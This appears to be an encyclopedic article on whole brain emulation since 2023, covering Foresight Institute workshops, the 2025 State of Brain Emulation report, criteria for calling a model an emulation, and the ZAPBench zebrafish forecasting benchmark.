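# Brain emulation workshops and state-of-the-field assessments since 2023

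## What brain emulation requires and who has assessed it since 2023

Whole brain emulation, often called "uploading" in popular writing, is the proposal to run a brain as a computer model. An emulation would produce the same outputs as the original brain by reproducing its internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches the outputs by other means is only a simulation. A faithful model would let neuroscientists run experiments they cannot run on living tissue, and clinicians could try treatments on it before giving them to patients. Some people also hope that software modelled on human brains would share human values, which is why the subject came to interest people who worry about advanced AI.

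Neurons are the cells that receive, combine and pass on signals. Most neurons in a human brain do this by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and travel along the cell's fibre. The fibre usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where an arriving spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

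### The three capabilities

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the longest of the recent assessments, divides brain emulation into three capabilities: recording what neurons do in a living animal, mapping how they connect in dead tissue, and building a model from both sets of data.

Researchers have to record neural activity before they map the brain, because mapping destroys it. They either insert electrodes, which pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons, or engineer the neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active and film them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond, which provides evidence of causation rather than only the correlations that passive recording gives. Modellers need these recordings, called functional data, to set the numbers in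 their equations, such as how readily a given neuron fires. They need further recordings to check whether the finished model predicts what the animal's neurons did.

To map an animal's brain after its death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope, finely enough to show single synapses. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people then correct its mistakes. The finished connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but much less about the molecules at each synapse, which help determine how strong a connection is and how excitable a cell is.

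In the third step, each neuron becomes a small set of equations with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Even one digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of parameters, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay for general readers that accompanies the 2025 report. The connectome determines which equations feed into which, and the recordings narrow down the parameters. Modellers can then connect the result to a virtual or robotic body, give it sensory input and compare its movements with the animal's. Where the movements differ, something is missing from the data or wrong in the model, so experimenters can use the comparison to decide what to measure next.

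A connectome alone leaves many parameters undetermined, and many different sets of parameters fit passive recordings equally well. Ideally, both kinds of data would come from the same animal, but this is rare. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the work began in 2019 and had cost more than $10 million, and researchers were still correcting the traced neurons when the essay appeared.

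Scaling up to larger brains is harder for recording neural activity than for imaging structure. Dead tissue keeps, so a team with enough microscopes and money can image it for years. Researchers have less time to record from a living mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single neurons to cover only part of any mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Modellers of a mouse or human brain would therefore have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

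The report follows five organisms, chosen because most of the relevant research uses them. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives their sizes:

| Organism | Neurons | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days after fertilisation | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
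| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. But neuron count is an imperfect guide to how difficult a brain is to emulate. The fly fits more neurons than the fish larva into half the space, and its fibres are finer than a mouse's, so imaging them requires higher resolution. Biologists believe that only a few of the worm's neurons fire spikes, so a method that relies on detecting spikes would miss most of what its nervous system does.

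### The 2008 roadmap and the gap after it

Most later work starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It combines an earlier white paper with additions from participants in a workshop the institute held in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to turn a science-fiction theme into an engineering problem with identifiable parts. The report covers scanning, image processing, the simulation of neurons, a simulated body and environment, computer requirements and validation, but leaves out philosophy and social consequences.

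Much of the roadmap rests on the hypothesis that a piece of cortex can be emulated without knowing why it is organised as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that it would be enough to have a complete database of the low-level parts and the local rules by which they change state from moment to moment. They knew that such a claim about a technology that did not exist could easily go untested, so they adopted a standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, under which designers of a theoretical technology should list their untested assumptions and propose experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. They called the roadmap a "first draft" and expected others to correct it.

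The basic procedure in 2008 was to scan a particular brain's structure in detail and build software from the scan. The 2008 document had no separate chapter on recording living neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues make it the first of their three capabilities. This is probably the largest change of plan between the two documents, and it reflects how hard it has proved to infer a neuron's behaviour from its anatomy.

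Fifteen years after the roadmap, the organisers of the *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies, wrote that they knew of no significant or comprehensive evaluation since. Rapid progress in AI had made them want one soon. Techniques had changed a good deal since the roadmap. Schons's project page, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, lists developments including light-sheet microscopy, expansion microscopy (which swells tissue so that ordinary microscopes can resolve it), the control of neurons with light, and modern machine learning. Knowledge of these developments was scattered across hundreds of papers and, Schons adds, was mostly found in private conversations.

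An attempt to revise the roadmap began at Foresight's next workshop. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes a working group of six, including Sandberg, that expected the work to take a few months. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, also describes a group that aims to publish a substantially revised version. Five other people wrote the report that did appear in 2025, although Sandberg advised them and has called it the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he has seen.

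### The assessments since 2023

These documents are of very different kinds. Foresight's workshops brought together researchers, founders and funders for short talks and project proposals, so their proceedings record opinions and plans more than findings. The 2025 meeting, described on Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* page, ran mostly under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to attribute remarks outside the room, and only some of the talks are public. By 2026, emulation was only part of one of three themes at a broader event, Foresight Institute's *AI for Frontier & Meta Science*. The dates of both events come from Foresight Institute's *Workshops* list.

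Carboncopies addressed the narrower problem of turning brain data into a working model. Its site, *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, lists an online workshop on the subject with a release date of 22 February 2025. According to the announcement, *Brain Emulation Challenge Workshop*, the speakers would discuss artificial data generated from virtual brain tissue, which lets researchers test a method on a circuit they already understand.

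Two assessments come from outside these circles. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, estimated in 2023 what a complete mouse connectome would take. Schons recalls that its figures made emulation seem absurd at the time. In 2026 djbinder, a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, posted a sceptical memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. djbinder worked on it with an AI model and says that the ideas and main text are their own but that the model wrote most of the appendices, so the appendices warrant the most caution.

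| Date | Assessment | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 May 2023 | Foresight Institute workshop, Oxford; thirty researchers | State of the technology and whether effort could speed it up |
| 2023 | Wellcome Trust report | Cost and duration of a mouse connectome |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Foresight workshop, Berkeley, reported by Rao; about sixty people | Emulation and other neurotechnology as routes to safer AI |
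| 22 February 2025 (release) | Carboncopies online workshop | Turning brain data into working models; validation |
| 11–12 October 2025 | Foresight Institute workshop, San Francisco; about sixty people | Brain-computer interfaces, emulation and AGI |
| October 2025 (preprint), January 2026 (final) | Report by Zanichelli and colleagues | All three capabilities in five organisms |
| 2026 | Companion essay by Schons | The same for general readers, with dates and budgets |
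| 2026 | djbinder's memo | Whether emulation could arrive in time to affect AI |
| 28–30 September 2026 | Foresight Institute workshop, San Francisco area; about sixty people | AI for science, with emulation as part of one theme |

### How the 2025 report came about

Maximilian Schons, a physician who runs a research consultancy, and Isaak Freeman, a researcher at MIT, set out in November 2024 to write an article about brain emulation. They soon found they had no basis for half of what they wanted to claim. Their notes grew into a 175-page report with a public repository of 24 datasets and a cost calculator for emulation projects. Niccolò Zanichelli shares first authorship with Schons. Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, guided the work. Schons says the essay's estimates draw on more than 3,500 hours of research with colleagues and discussions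 with more than 50 researchers.

The preprint acknowledges 39 experts by name, and the project's later pages give the number as 40 or 41. Their affiliations include Google, MIT, Harvard and the Allen Institute, according to the report's *Contributors* page. Several invented or lead the development of the techniques under review. Ed Boyden is a pioneer of expansion microscopy, and Andrew Payne runs E11 Bio, which is trying to make connectomes cheaper. Developers know the details of their methods better than anyone, but they also have reasons to be hopeful about them.

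The Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded the project. Schons's page names Fieldcrest Ventures and also lists Schons's own firm, MxSchons GmbH. The preprint declares one competing interest, Shiu's equity in Eon Systems. Eon's founder and another staff member are among the experts thanked. The web edition adds that Schons's firm coordinated the project and administered the authors' funds. It also discloses that the authors used large language models to search the literature, extract data from papers and draft some sections. They say they checked all of this work.

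The assessments are also not independent of one another. Four of the report's five authors attended at least one Foresight workshop. Sandberg co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, chaired the 2023 workshop, co-chaired the 2024 one and advised on the 2025 report. Randal Koene of Carboncopies attended the original 2007 meeting and spoke at both the 2023 and 2024 workshops. *How Far Are We from Human Brain Simulation* (Allen Institute, 2026) described the report as the first stocktaking on such a scale in almost 20 years, but the institute was publicising its own investigator's work. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones, and the published measurements the report collects are stronger evidence than the number of people who share its outlook.

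The authors leave out ethics and social effects, and they do not ask whether an emulation would be conscious or would preserve a person's character. They only briefly cover neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons behave) and plasticity (the changes in synapses through which brains learn), and they do not cover in detail which genes and proteins are active in each cell. The biological gaps matter more, because the authors themselves consider it an open question which of these details an emulation needs. Some of their figures also come from informal sources. For example, they base their estimate that less than 5% of existing neural recordings are publicly available on private conversations with experts.

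Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 when the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They concede that the numbers are hard to pin down and describe no method of counting. The lower figure is at least plausible, since the same few dozen names recur at the workshops. They give it in the first paragraph of the preface because they hope to recruit people, and they argue that one person joining or leaving a field this small can change its course.

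## How the Foresight Institute workshops worked and what they proposed

The 2023 and 2024 workshops each ran for two days, with invited participants. The Foresight Institute lists 29 attendees at the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire, 21 of whom gave talks. Participants then formed working groups around problems raised in the talks, and each group drafted a project and presented it to the room. Participants voted for the project they found most promising, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. At the 2024 workshop in Berkeley, according to Rao, participants heard three rounds of talks, voted on broad approaches and then formed groups to explore them.

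### Who took part

The 2023 meeting included neuroscientists such as Bobby Kasthuri of the University of Chicago, AI safety researchers such as Lisa Thiergart, and founders such as Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of cheap emulations, also spoke. In 2024 attendance doubled to about sixty. The newcomers included Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and Max Hodak of Science, which develops neural implants.

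Foresight thanked its 2023 sponsors without naming them. The 2024 sponsors were two technology companies, AE Studio and Protocol Labs, whose money subsidised places for junior researchers. Juan Benet of Protocol Labs also spoke on how to speed up neurotechnology, and two people from AE Studio joined the group on "prosocial" AI, an approach the company was researching.

Foresight chose the guests, and most of them already worked on emulation or something close to it, so their agreement that the subject deserves more effort is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general think. The organisers wrote in 2023 that the wider neuroscience community remained sceptical, which they attributed to past setbacks, funding problems and a reputation for science fiction. Zanichelli, a participant who later co-wrote the 2025 report, also questioned whether wiring maps or recordings from implants would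 be enough to reconstruct a human brain faithfully. In 2024 Sandberg devoted a talk to critics, whom he called an "unpaid focus group", and proposed clearer measures of success as part of the response to them. Neither workshop report includes a reply from an outside critic.

### The eight projects of 2023

The Foresight Institute published the 2023 projects in order of votes, without the vote counts.

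| Place | Project | Estimated budget | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparison of brain-imaging methods | $5,000–50,000 | 4–6 months |
| 2 | Simplest set of neurons to upload | $550,000 to just under $1 million, plus building costs | about a year for a proof of concept |
| 3 | Brain-computer interfaces for AI safety | under $1 million per experiment | under 6 months for the first experiments |
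| 4 | "Neural pretty-printer" | $750,000 | 6 months |
| 5 | Search for a minimum viable upload | about $50,000 | 6 months |
| 6 | Lo-fi mouse upload | about $10 million | not given |
| 7 | Recovering function from incomplete scans | not given | 1–6 months or more |
| 8 | Brain model that includes glia | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years for a complete model |

The winning group wanted to survey every serious method of imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins in three dimensions, including somewhat speculative ones. It would compare them on resolution, speed and cost, so that funders could choose which to develop. The runners-up proposed to find the smallest neural system worth emulating, perhaps a few cells, a slice of tissue or a very simple animal. They would upload it and check that the copy had kept a memory. They would use each failure to learn what information was missing,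 then move to a more complex system. Beyond the first stage, they hoped to raise $600,000 for software and $2 million for the biology.

The group that took third place wanted to know which uses of brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from a living brain or send signals into it, might make advanced AI safer. It borrowed a method from statistics for choosing among them. In a "multi-armed bandit" problem, a gambler faces many slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited budget between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. One solution, the upper confidence bound algorithm, scores each machine by its average payout plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the gambler plays that machine more. The gambler always plays the machine with the highest score. Similarly, the group would run many cheap experiments at once and gradually concentrate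 on the most promising. The analogy is loose because a gambler learns the payout at once and can play thousands of times, whereas an experiment on interfaces could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and would not directly measure how much safer AI had become.

The three grants totaled $6,000, and none paid for an experiment. The first went towards a follow-up workshop where the imaging group would write its survey. The second paid for one contributor's time to write a full experimental plan and apply for funding, and the third went towards a chart of current and expected interface technologies. The ranking therefore shows little more than which ideas the participants chose to work out on paper next.

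Two of the unfunded projects used artificial neural networks as stand-ins for brains, because researchers know exactly how these networks are wired and what they do. The neural pretty-printer would convert an artificial network into a detailed model of biological neurons, then draw its neurons and synapses as physical shapes. A team could run its reconstruction software on the drawing and compare the result with the original network. The project on incomplete scans would delete information from a network to mimic a poor scan, then test whether machine learning could restore the lost performance. Koene of Carboncopies was arguing for a related approach with virtual brain tissue.

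The lo-fi mouse upload was the most radical proposal and the most expensive of those with a stated budget. The group wanted to copy a mouse without first understanding its brain. They would film and record the animal throughout its life, then train an artificial neural network to produce the same behaviour. They assumed that some existing kind of AI model was powerful enough, and that the work would be to find the right starting structure and the right limits on its wiring. A scan of the connectome would help to check that the model and the mouse worked alike. According to a longer summary that the Foresight Institute (2023) published with the group's presentation, the team might scan only selected parts at high resolution to reduce the volume of data. The final test would compare how the model of a two-year-old mouse and the real mouse reacted to new tasks.

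That scan matters because many different networks could produce the behaviour on the film. A model trained on film alone would therefore be only a simulation.

The project that came last in the vote, the eighth, would have added glia to brain models, along with signals that travel between cells outside the synapses. Glia are the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons, and Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University had complained in his talk that earlier speakers ignored them. The project would have begun with a workshop, a postdoctoral researcher and a reward for anyone who succeeded in manipulating glial function. It may have come last because of its 50-year timetable or the voters' interests, and its rank is not evidence that an emulation can do without glia.

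### The four pathways of 2024

Before the 2024 workshop, the organisers chose several ways neurotechnology might help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Rao's report groups the results under four of them.

Hi-fi emulation, the approach envisaged in the 2008 roadmap, would build a digital brain from detailed biological maps. Lo-fi emulation uses machine learning to fit a model to recordings of behaviour and neural activity, without trying to reproduce every mechanism. The brain-computer interface pathway would improve people instead of copying them, and its working group also considered gene editing in embryos and gene therapy in adults. Researchers on the prosocial pathway would study how brains produce empathy and cooperation and build similar mechanisms into AI.

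The participants listed benefits and risks for each. Leaving aside whether a pathway could deliver before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most cognitive work that people do), the main entries were these:

| Pathway | Benefits listed | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation | A faithful enough copy of a human shares human values; helps people stay competitive with AI; could protect humanity from other catastrophes | Technical difficulty; early versions would lack a brain's full complexity |
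| Lo-fi emulation | Human-like minds that are easy to modify and run on current AI methods; could correct hi-fi models against real activity and behaviour | Too little data; unreliable in unfamiliar situations; abuse of large behavioural and neural datasets; harder to test for suffering |
| Brain-computer interfaces and enhancement | Smarter people have a better chance of solving alignment and could speed up the other pathways | Smarter people could also build dangerous technology faster; concentration of power; drifting values; harm to mental health |
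| Prosocial AI | AI that is more capable as well as safer; could be tested at small scale first | AI that understands feelings without sharing them; developers might ignore the methods |

These lists came from a discussion, without probabilities or weights, and some are argued more fully than others. The benefit claimed for hi-fi emulation is mostly assumed. Maria Avramidou of Oxford University examined it in her talk at the same workshop. She accepted that a successful emulation should begin with the values of a biological human, but asked what would happen afterwards. If emulations can copy themselves, the ones that spread most will come to dominate, and their values may drift from the original ones. In her view, their environment would determine how far, so people would have to design it carefully. The safety of emulations would therefore depend on institutions as well as on the accuracy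 of the copy.

The prosocial group made the unusually strong claim that its methods would make AI systems better at their work. It expected a negative "alignment tax", the term for the performance or money given up to make an AI safe. Its plan drew on attention schema theory, the theory that a brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio had just reported that neural networks trained to model themselves became simpler, and therefore easier for other agents to predict. Being easier to predict may help agents cooperate, but it is not the same as having a strong aversion to harming people, which the group named as one of its goals. De Lucena was a member of the group, and AE Studio was sponsoring the event.

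The hi-fi group consisted of Zanichelli, Isaak Freeman and Michael Andregg, who was then at the computing company Fathom Radiant. They defined success as a working mouse connectome that drug developers could use. They judged hi-fi emulation safer than lo-fi, though they thought a combination might be best. The lo-fi group, which was more than twice as large, wanted to learn how the scale and resolution of recordings affect the quality of the resulting model. It also suggested switching parts of the system on or off to test whether the model had captured cause and effect.

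Rao's comparison also covers brain-like AGI and a new emulation roadmap. Brain-like AGI, designed on principles from neuroscience, might be easier to interpret, but the same research could hasten an unsafe version. A new roadmap would help the other projects but might also commit researchers to one approach too early.

Rao also printed a survey of what participants saw as the top barrier to emulation research. The options were a lack of funding, a lack of neuroscience expertise, a lack of research paradigms and start-ups to guide the work, a lack of interest from the wider AI safety community, a lack of interest because AI safety offers so much else to do, and "other". The chart's scale runs only to 12, which suggests that no answer drew more than about a dozen votes. Only "other" allowed respondents to say that the science itself might be too hard, so the survey mostly measured which kind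 of support they thought was most lacking.

The previous year's discussion covered more topics. Participants pointed out that emulation would probably need a large organisation run like an engineering project, while universities reward small teams and short-term results. They thought the Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar European programme, had damaged the field's credibility. They also raised ethical problems that money would not solve, such as how to treat emulated laboratory animals and what a failed upload might experience.

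### How reliable the written record is

Rao calls the groups' cost and time estimates "ballpark" figures for comparison only and says that participants did not all agree on them. The figures also conflict. The 2024 comparison puts a lo-fi mouse emulation at more than $20 million, but the lo-fi group's summary puts mouse studies at $5–10 million. Groups of three to eight people made these estimates in about an afternoon, and neither report shows the calculations.

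The summaries of talks need similar care. They relay speakers' claims without checking them against published data or other speakers' claims, and some contain obvious errors. In one sentence of the 2023 report, Logan Collins, who works on X-ray imaging, suggests both that a synchrotron could image a human brain in ten seconds and that doing so would take about a year. The ten seconds presumably applied to a small piece of tissue. The 2023 summary of the search for a minimum viable upload begins by describing a different project, the one on incomplete scans. The 2024 report calls Harvard's Lichtman Lab the "Lyman Lab" and in one place writes "kinomics" for connectomics, which look like transcription software errors. The speakers' own papers, or at least the recordings, are better sources for technical claims.

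### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

Foresight held the next workshop in San Francisco in October 2025, again with talks, working groups and project proposals. Discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, and Foresight's event page lists no projects or winners. The page links to recordings of six talks and an introduction by Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president. Ed Boyden spoke on the technological path to simulating a whole brain, Kasthuri on mapping brains at industrial scale, and Andrew Payne on what circuit mapping could achieve in five years. Ann Kennedy and Talmo Pereira discussed models of animal behaviour, and the investor Amy Kruse gave a funder's view.

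The 2025 guest list has more than 80 people, rather than the 60 mentioned in the announcement, and many were from companies that make brain implants, including Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy all sent people in 2024, but none of them is on the 2025 list. Sandberg and Koene, regulars at the earlier meetings, are also missing. Foresight's neurotechnology meeting seems to have been moving from emulation as a safety strategy towards the wider neurotechnology industry, although its full title still mentioned both emulation and AGI.

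At the broader meeting of September 2026, one theme covered brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces and brain-inspired AI. The other themes were longevity and nanotechnology, and better infrastructure for research. The Foresight Institute lists no separate neurotechnology workshop for that year. The Chatham House Rule applied again. Participants applied for a place and paid for it. The institute offered a presentation slot to sponsors who gave $15,000 or more, so a talk there may reflect a sponsor's payment as well as the organisers' judgement.

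### What became of the larger plans

In 2023 participants broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed a successor, and they outlined its audience and chapters. Foresight planned to publish it at the 2024 workshop, but it was still at the planning stage when that workshop met. A two-person team was to lead the writing. The roadmap was to have chapters on success criteria, validation, approaches and timelines, and long appendices on subjects from scanning to AI safety. Foresight's 2025 programme included a talk called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap", which may have referred to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues that appeared as a preprint the same month. In October 2026 Foresight's *Neurotechnology* page offered recordings, fellowships and a seminar group, but no roadmap.

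The winning project of 2023 was meant to contribute to that document. Rao mentions a preprint by Collins and colleagues that compares technologies for imaging whole brains. Rao does not connect the preprint with the project, but it addresses the same question and may be the closest thing to a result.

The lo-fi mouse idea came only sixth in the 2023 vote but attracted the largest promise of money. In 2024 Foresight said it would launch a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain. It later divided the competition into three stages. For the first, it called for proposals to record mice behaving naturally in a varied environment, with neural recordings where these would help predict what the animal did next. Entrants in the later stages would submit models, and the organisers would use the data to train or judge them. Collecting data first was sensible, since a lack of data was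 first among the risks participants had listed for the lo-fi pathway.

Foresight Institute has probably paused or dropped the prize. Its announcement of the 2025 workshop, *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), describes the prize as running, and its staff profile *Niamh Peren* still listed it that December. By October 2026, Foresight's donation page, *Fund the science and technology of the future*, no longer included it among the prizes described. None of these pages names a winner at any stage.

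Also in 2024, Foresight was seeking donors for a $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize for whole brain emulation. The programme does not appear on the 2026 donation page. Emulation researchers can apply to Foresight's general AI safety grants, which began in 2023 and usually range from $10,000 to $100,000. Three early recipients, Collins, Roman Bauer and Catalin Mitelut, presented their work at the 2024 workshop. Bauer models how a brain grows from a single cell, and Mitelut builds models of rodent behaviour. Collins and Bauer had also spoken in 2023.

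The total is hard to establish. The 2025 announcement gives $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology alone, while the donation page gives $2–5 million a year for a programme that also covers computer security, longevity, nanotechnology and space. The second figure is more plausible because it covers everything the programme funds. Recent recipients include Boyden and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania, who aim to measure how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs and so simulate a complete brain for the first time. If their grant was in the usual range, it could pay for only a small part of that work.

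## What counts as an emulation and how it could be tested

If Boyden and Kording simulate a complete worm brain, other researchers will need a way to tell whether the result is an emulation. Since 2023, several groups have proposed definitions, checklists and tests. Critics used some of these in March 2026, when a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take the distinction between simulation and emulation from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes. The builders of an emulation choose its level of biological detail.

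Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so the model has no access to what the writer left out.

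The diary is an easy case because it contains so little information. The failures of a model trained on a lifetime of recordings, like the lo-fi mouse proposed in 2023, would be much harder to find. Testers would have to put the model in situations unlike its training data or examine its internal workings.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) also makes the definition depend on what the emulation is for. An emulator of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, copies the machine's instruction set and timing so that old software runs unchanged, but everything beneath that level can differ. Builders of a brain emulation must also decide what to copy and what to replace, but nobody knows how much physiological detail thinking depends on. A model for testing drugs could presumably leave out details that a model meant to preserve a person would need.

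Researchers quoted in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?* want a "digital twin", a model of one living person's brain that they can keep updating. Their "measurement-defined emulation scale" ties the fidelity such a model can reach to how finely, completely and repeatedly researchers can measure the brain. Simulating more cells would not help unless researchers could observe what those cells do in that person.

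### The checklist for a minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues list the properties a model needs to count as an emulation, and they call a model that has them a minimal brain emulation. Such a model may still be inaccurate, so researchers would have to measure its faithfulness separately by comparing its predictions with the animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales of biological detail. They use four more scales for what a model produces: the complexity of its behaviour, its personality traits, its performance in unfamiliar situations, and how long it can keep learning. The table below gives the two ends of each biological scale and the minimum stated in their web edition.

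| Property | Least detailed | Most detailed | Minimum in the web edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | Small circuit | About the whole body | About all neurons |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons | Diverse |
| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | Not mentioned |
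| Neuron detail | Units without spikes | Compartment models | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not mentioned |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough for spikes |

A point neuron has no spatial extent, so all its inputs add up in one place. A compartment model divides the cell into connected electrical parts, so inputs on the same branch can interact before they affect the rest of the cell.

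The preprint and the web edition do not quite agree on the requirements. In the preprint, the label "minimal brain emulation" stands beside the most detailed level of every scale, although according to the caption, the entries in bold make up the minimum. Taken literally, the label would require microsecond resolution and synapses that grow and disappear, far more than the web edition requires. However, the web edition has a stricter threshold for calling a model "whole brain". It requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the preprint requires 90% of the animal's neurons.

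No existing model clearly meets even the more lenient list. Of the report's five organisms, only the worm and the fly had finished connectomes when the report was published, which rules out every model of a zebrafish, mouse or human. BAAIWorm, a detailed worm model from 2024, includes 136 of about 300 neurons. The fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 comes closest. It has just over 127,400 of the fly brain's 140,000 neurons, or about 91%, which meets the preprint's threshold but not the web edition's. It also distinguishes neurons mainly by whether they excite or inhibit others, which is probably too crude to count as diverse cell types.

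The project also scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all of them, and some features were missing from every model. The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), reports that the comparison covered twelve models and describes them as strong on connectivity but weak on behavioural validation.

Setting a minimum may seem odd while the necessary details remain unknown, and some of the cited evidence suggests that the web edition's list is too short. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head, recorded the responses of others, and found that signals often travel differently from what one would predict from the wiring, because some of them pass outside the synapses. A model without neuromodulation could therefore satisfy the list and still model the worm inaccurately. A model without long-term plasticity could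 not form new memories.

Other evidence suggests the list may be too strict. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. If the worms still behave much alike, a model of a typical worm may not need every synapse in the right place, although a model of a particular worm might.

The list is a sensible rule for using the word "emulation", though it does not establish what a brain needs. The definition lets the builder choose the level of detail, so without such a rule anyone could call a crude model an emulation by choosing a coarse enough level. Researchers should expect to revise the list as experiments on small animals show which details matter.

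### Predicting the activity of a fish's brain

Researchers have to compare a model with an animal to find out whether the model is accurate. They cannot expect an exact match, because small errors grow as a model runs, and an animal's brain responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same thing. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested tolerating deviations smaller than the brain's own variation between repeated trials.

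The most developed test of this kind uses a zebrafish larva that researchers at Harvard, Google and Janelia recorded and then imaged. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned the recording into a public forecasting benchmark. Earlier benchmarks covered only a small part of the brain. For example, the Sensorium competition's benchmark included less than 0.1% of a mouse's neurons.

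The fish was six days old. The researchers held its head still but left its tail free, and projected moving patterns around it. They used electrical signals from the tail to estimate how hard the fish was trying to swim, and moved the patterns accordingly. Over about two hours they presented nine visual conditions, including drifting stripes, flashes and darkness. A microscope scanned the brain 7,879 times, once every 0.914 seconds. Software corrected for gradual changes in the brain's shape, outlined 71,721 probable neurons and extracted the changing brightness of each, which is an indirect measure of its spikes.

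A model receives a stretch of past activity and has to predict the next 32 scans, or about half a minute. In the short version of the task it sees only four scans, less than four seconds of activity. In the long version it sees 256, or almost four minutes. (Zanichelli and colleagues give the figure as ten seconds, which matches neither version.) The score is the mean absolute error, calculated separately for each step *h* into the future:

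MAE(*h*) = (1 / *TN*) × Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

The sum runs over all *N* neurons and all *T* starting points in the test data, and a lower score is better. For eight of the conditions, the researchers used 70% of the recording to train models, 10% to choose between versions and 20% for the final test. They used the ninth condition, in which the light was brighter on one side, only for testing.

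Lueckmann and colleagues compared several machine-learning models with two simple rules that need no training. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other predicts that each neuron's activity will match its average at the same point in earlier repetitions of the stimulus.

The trained models mostly beat both rules, but not by enough to suggest that the problem is nearly solved. When models were given only four scans and had to predict 32 steps ahead, 53 of 120 runs beat the rule based on past responses to the stimulus. Giving models more past scans helped most with predictions further ahead. A model that worked directly on the three-dimensional video did best on the short version of the task, especially one step ahead. It kept that one-step advantage in the condition not included in its training, but not over longer periods. Errors clustered in certain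 places, including the pallium, a region of the forebrain probably involved in learning and memory.

In the long version of ZAPBench, a model called Time-Mix predicted each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past, yet it did about as well as models that could combine information across the brain. A model can therefore score well on ZAPBench without any knowledge of the circuit, and for now the leading entries are simulations in the strict sense. This may change once the fish's connectome is ready and modellers can test whether the wiring improves their forecasts.

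Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the score. Mean absolute error captures little about the statistical character of brain activity, so a model could score well with smooth, conservative forecasts that look nothing like real activity. They suggest adding measures of whether the predicted activity is physically realistic. They also do not know the best possible score, because some brain activity is random and some responds to smells, touch and other influences that the experiment did not control.

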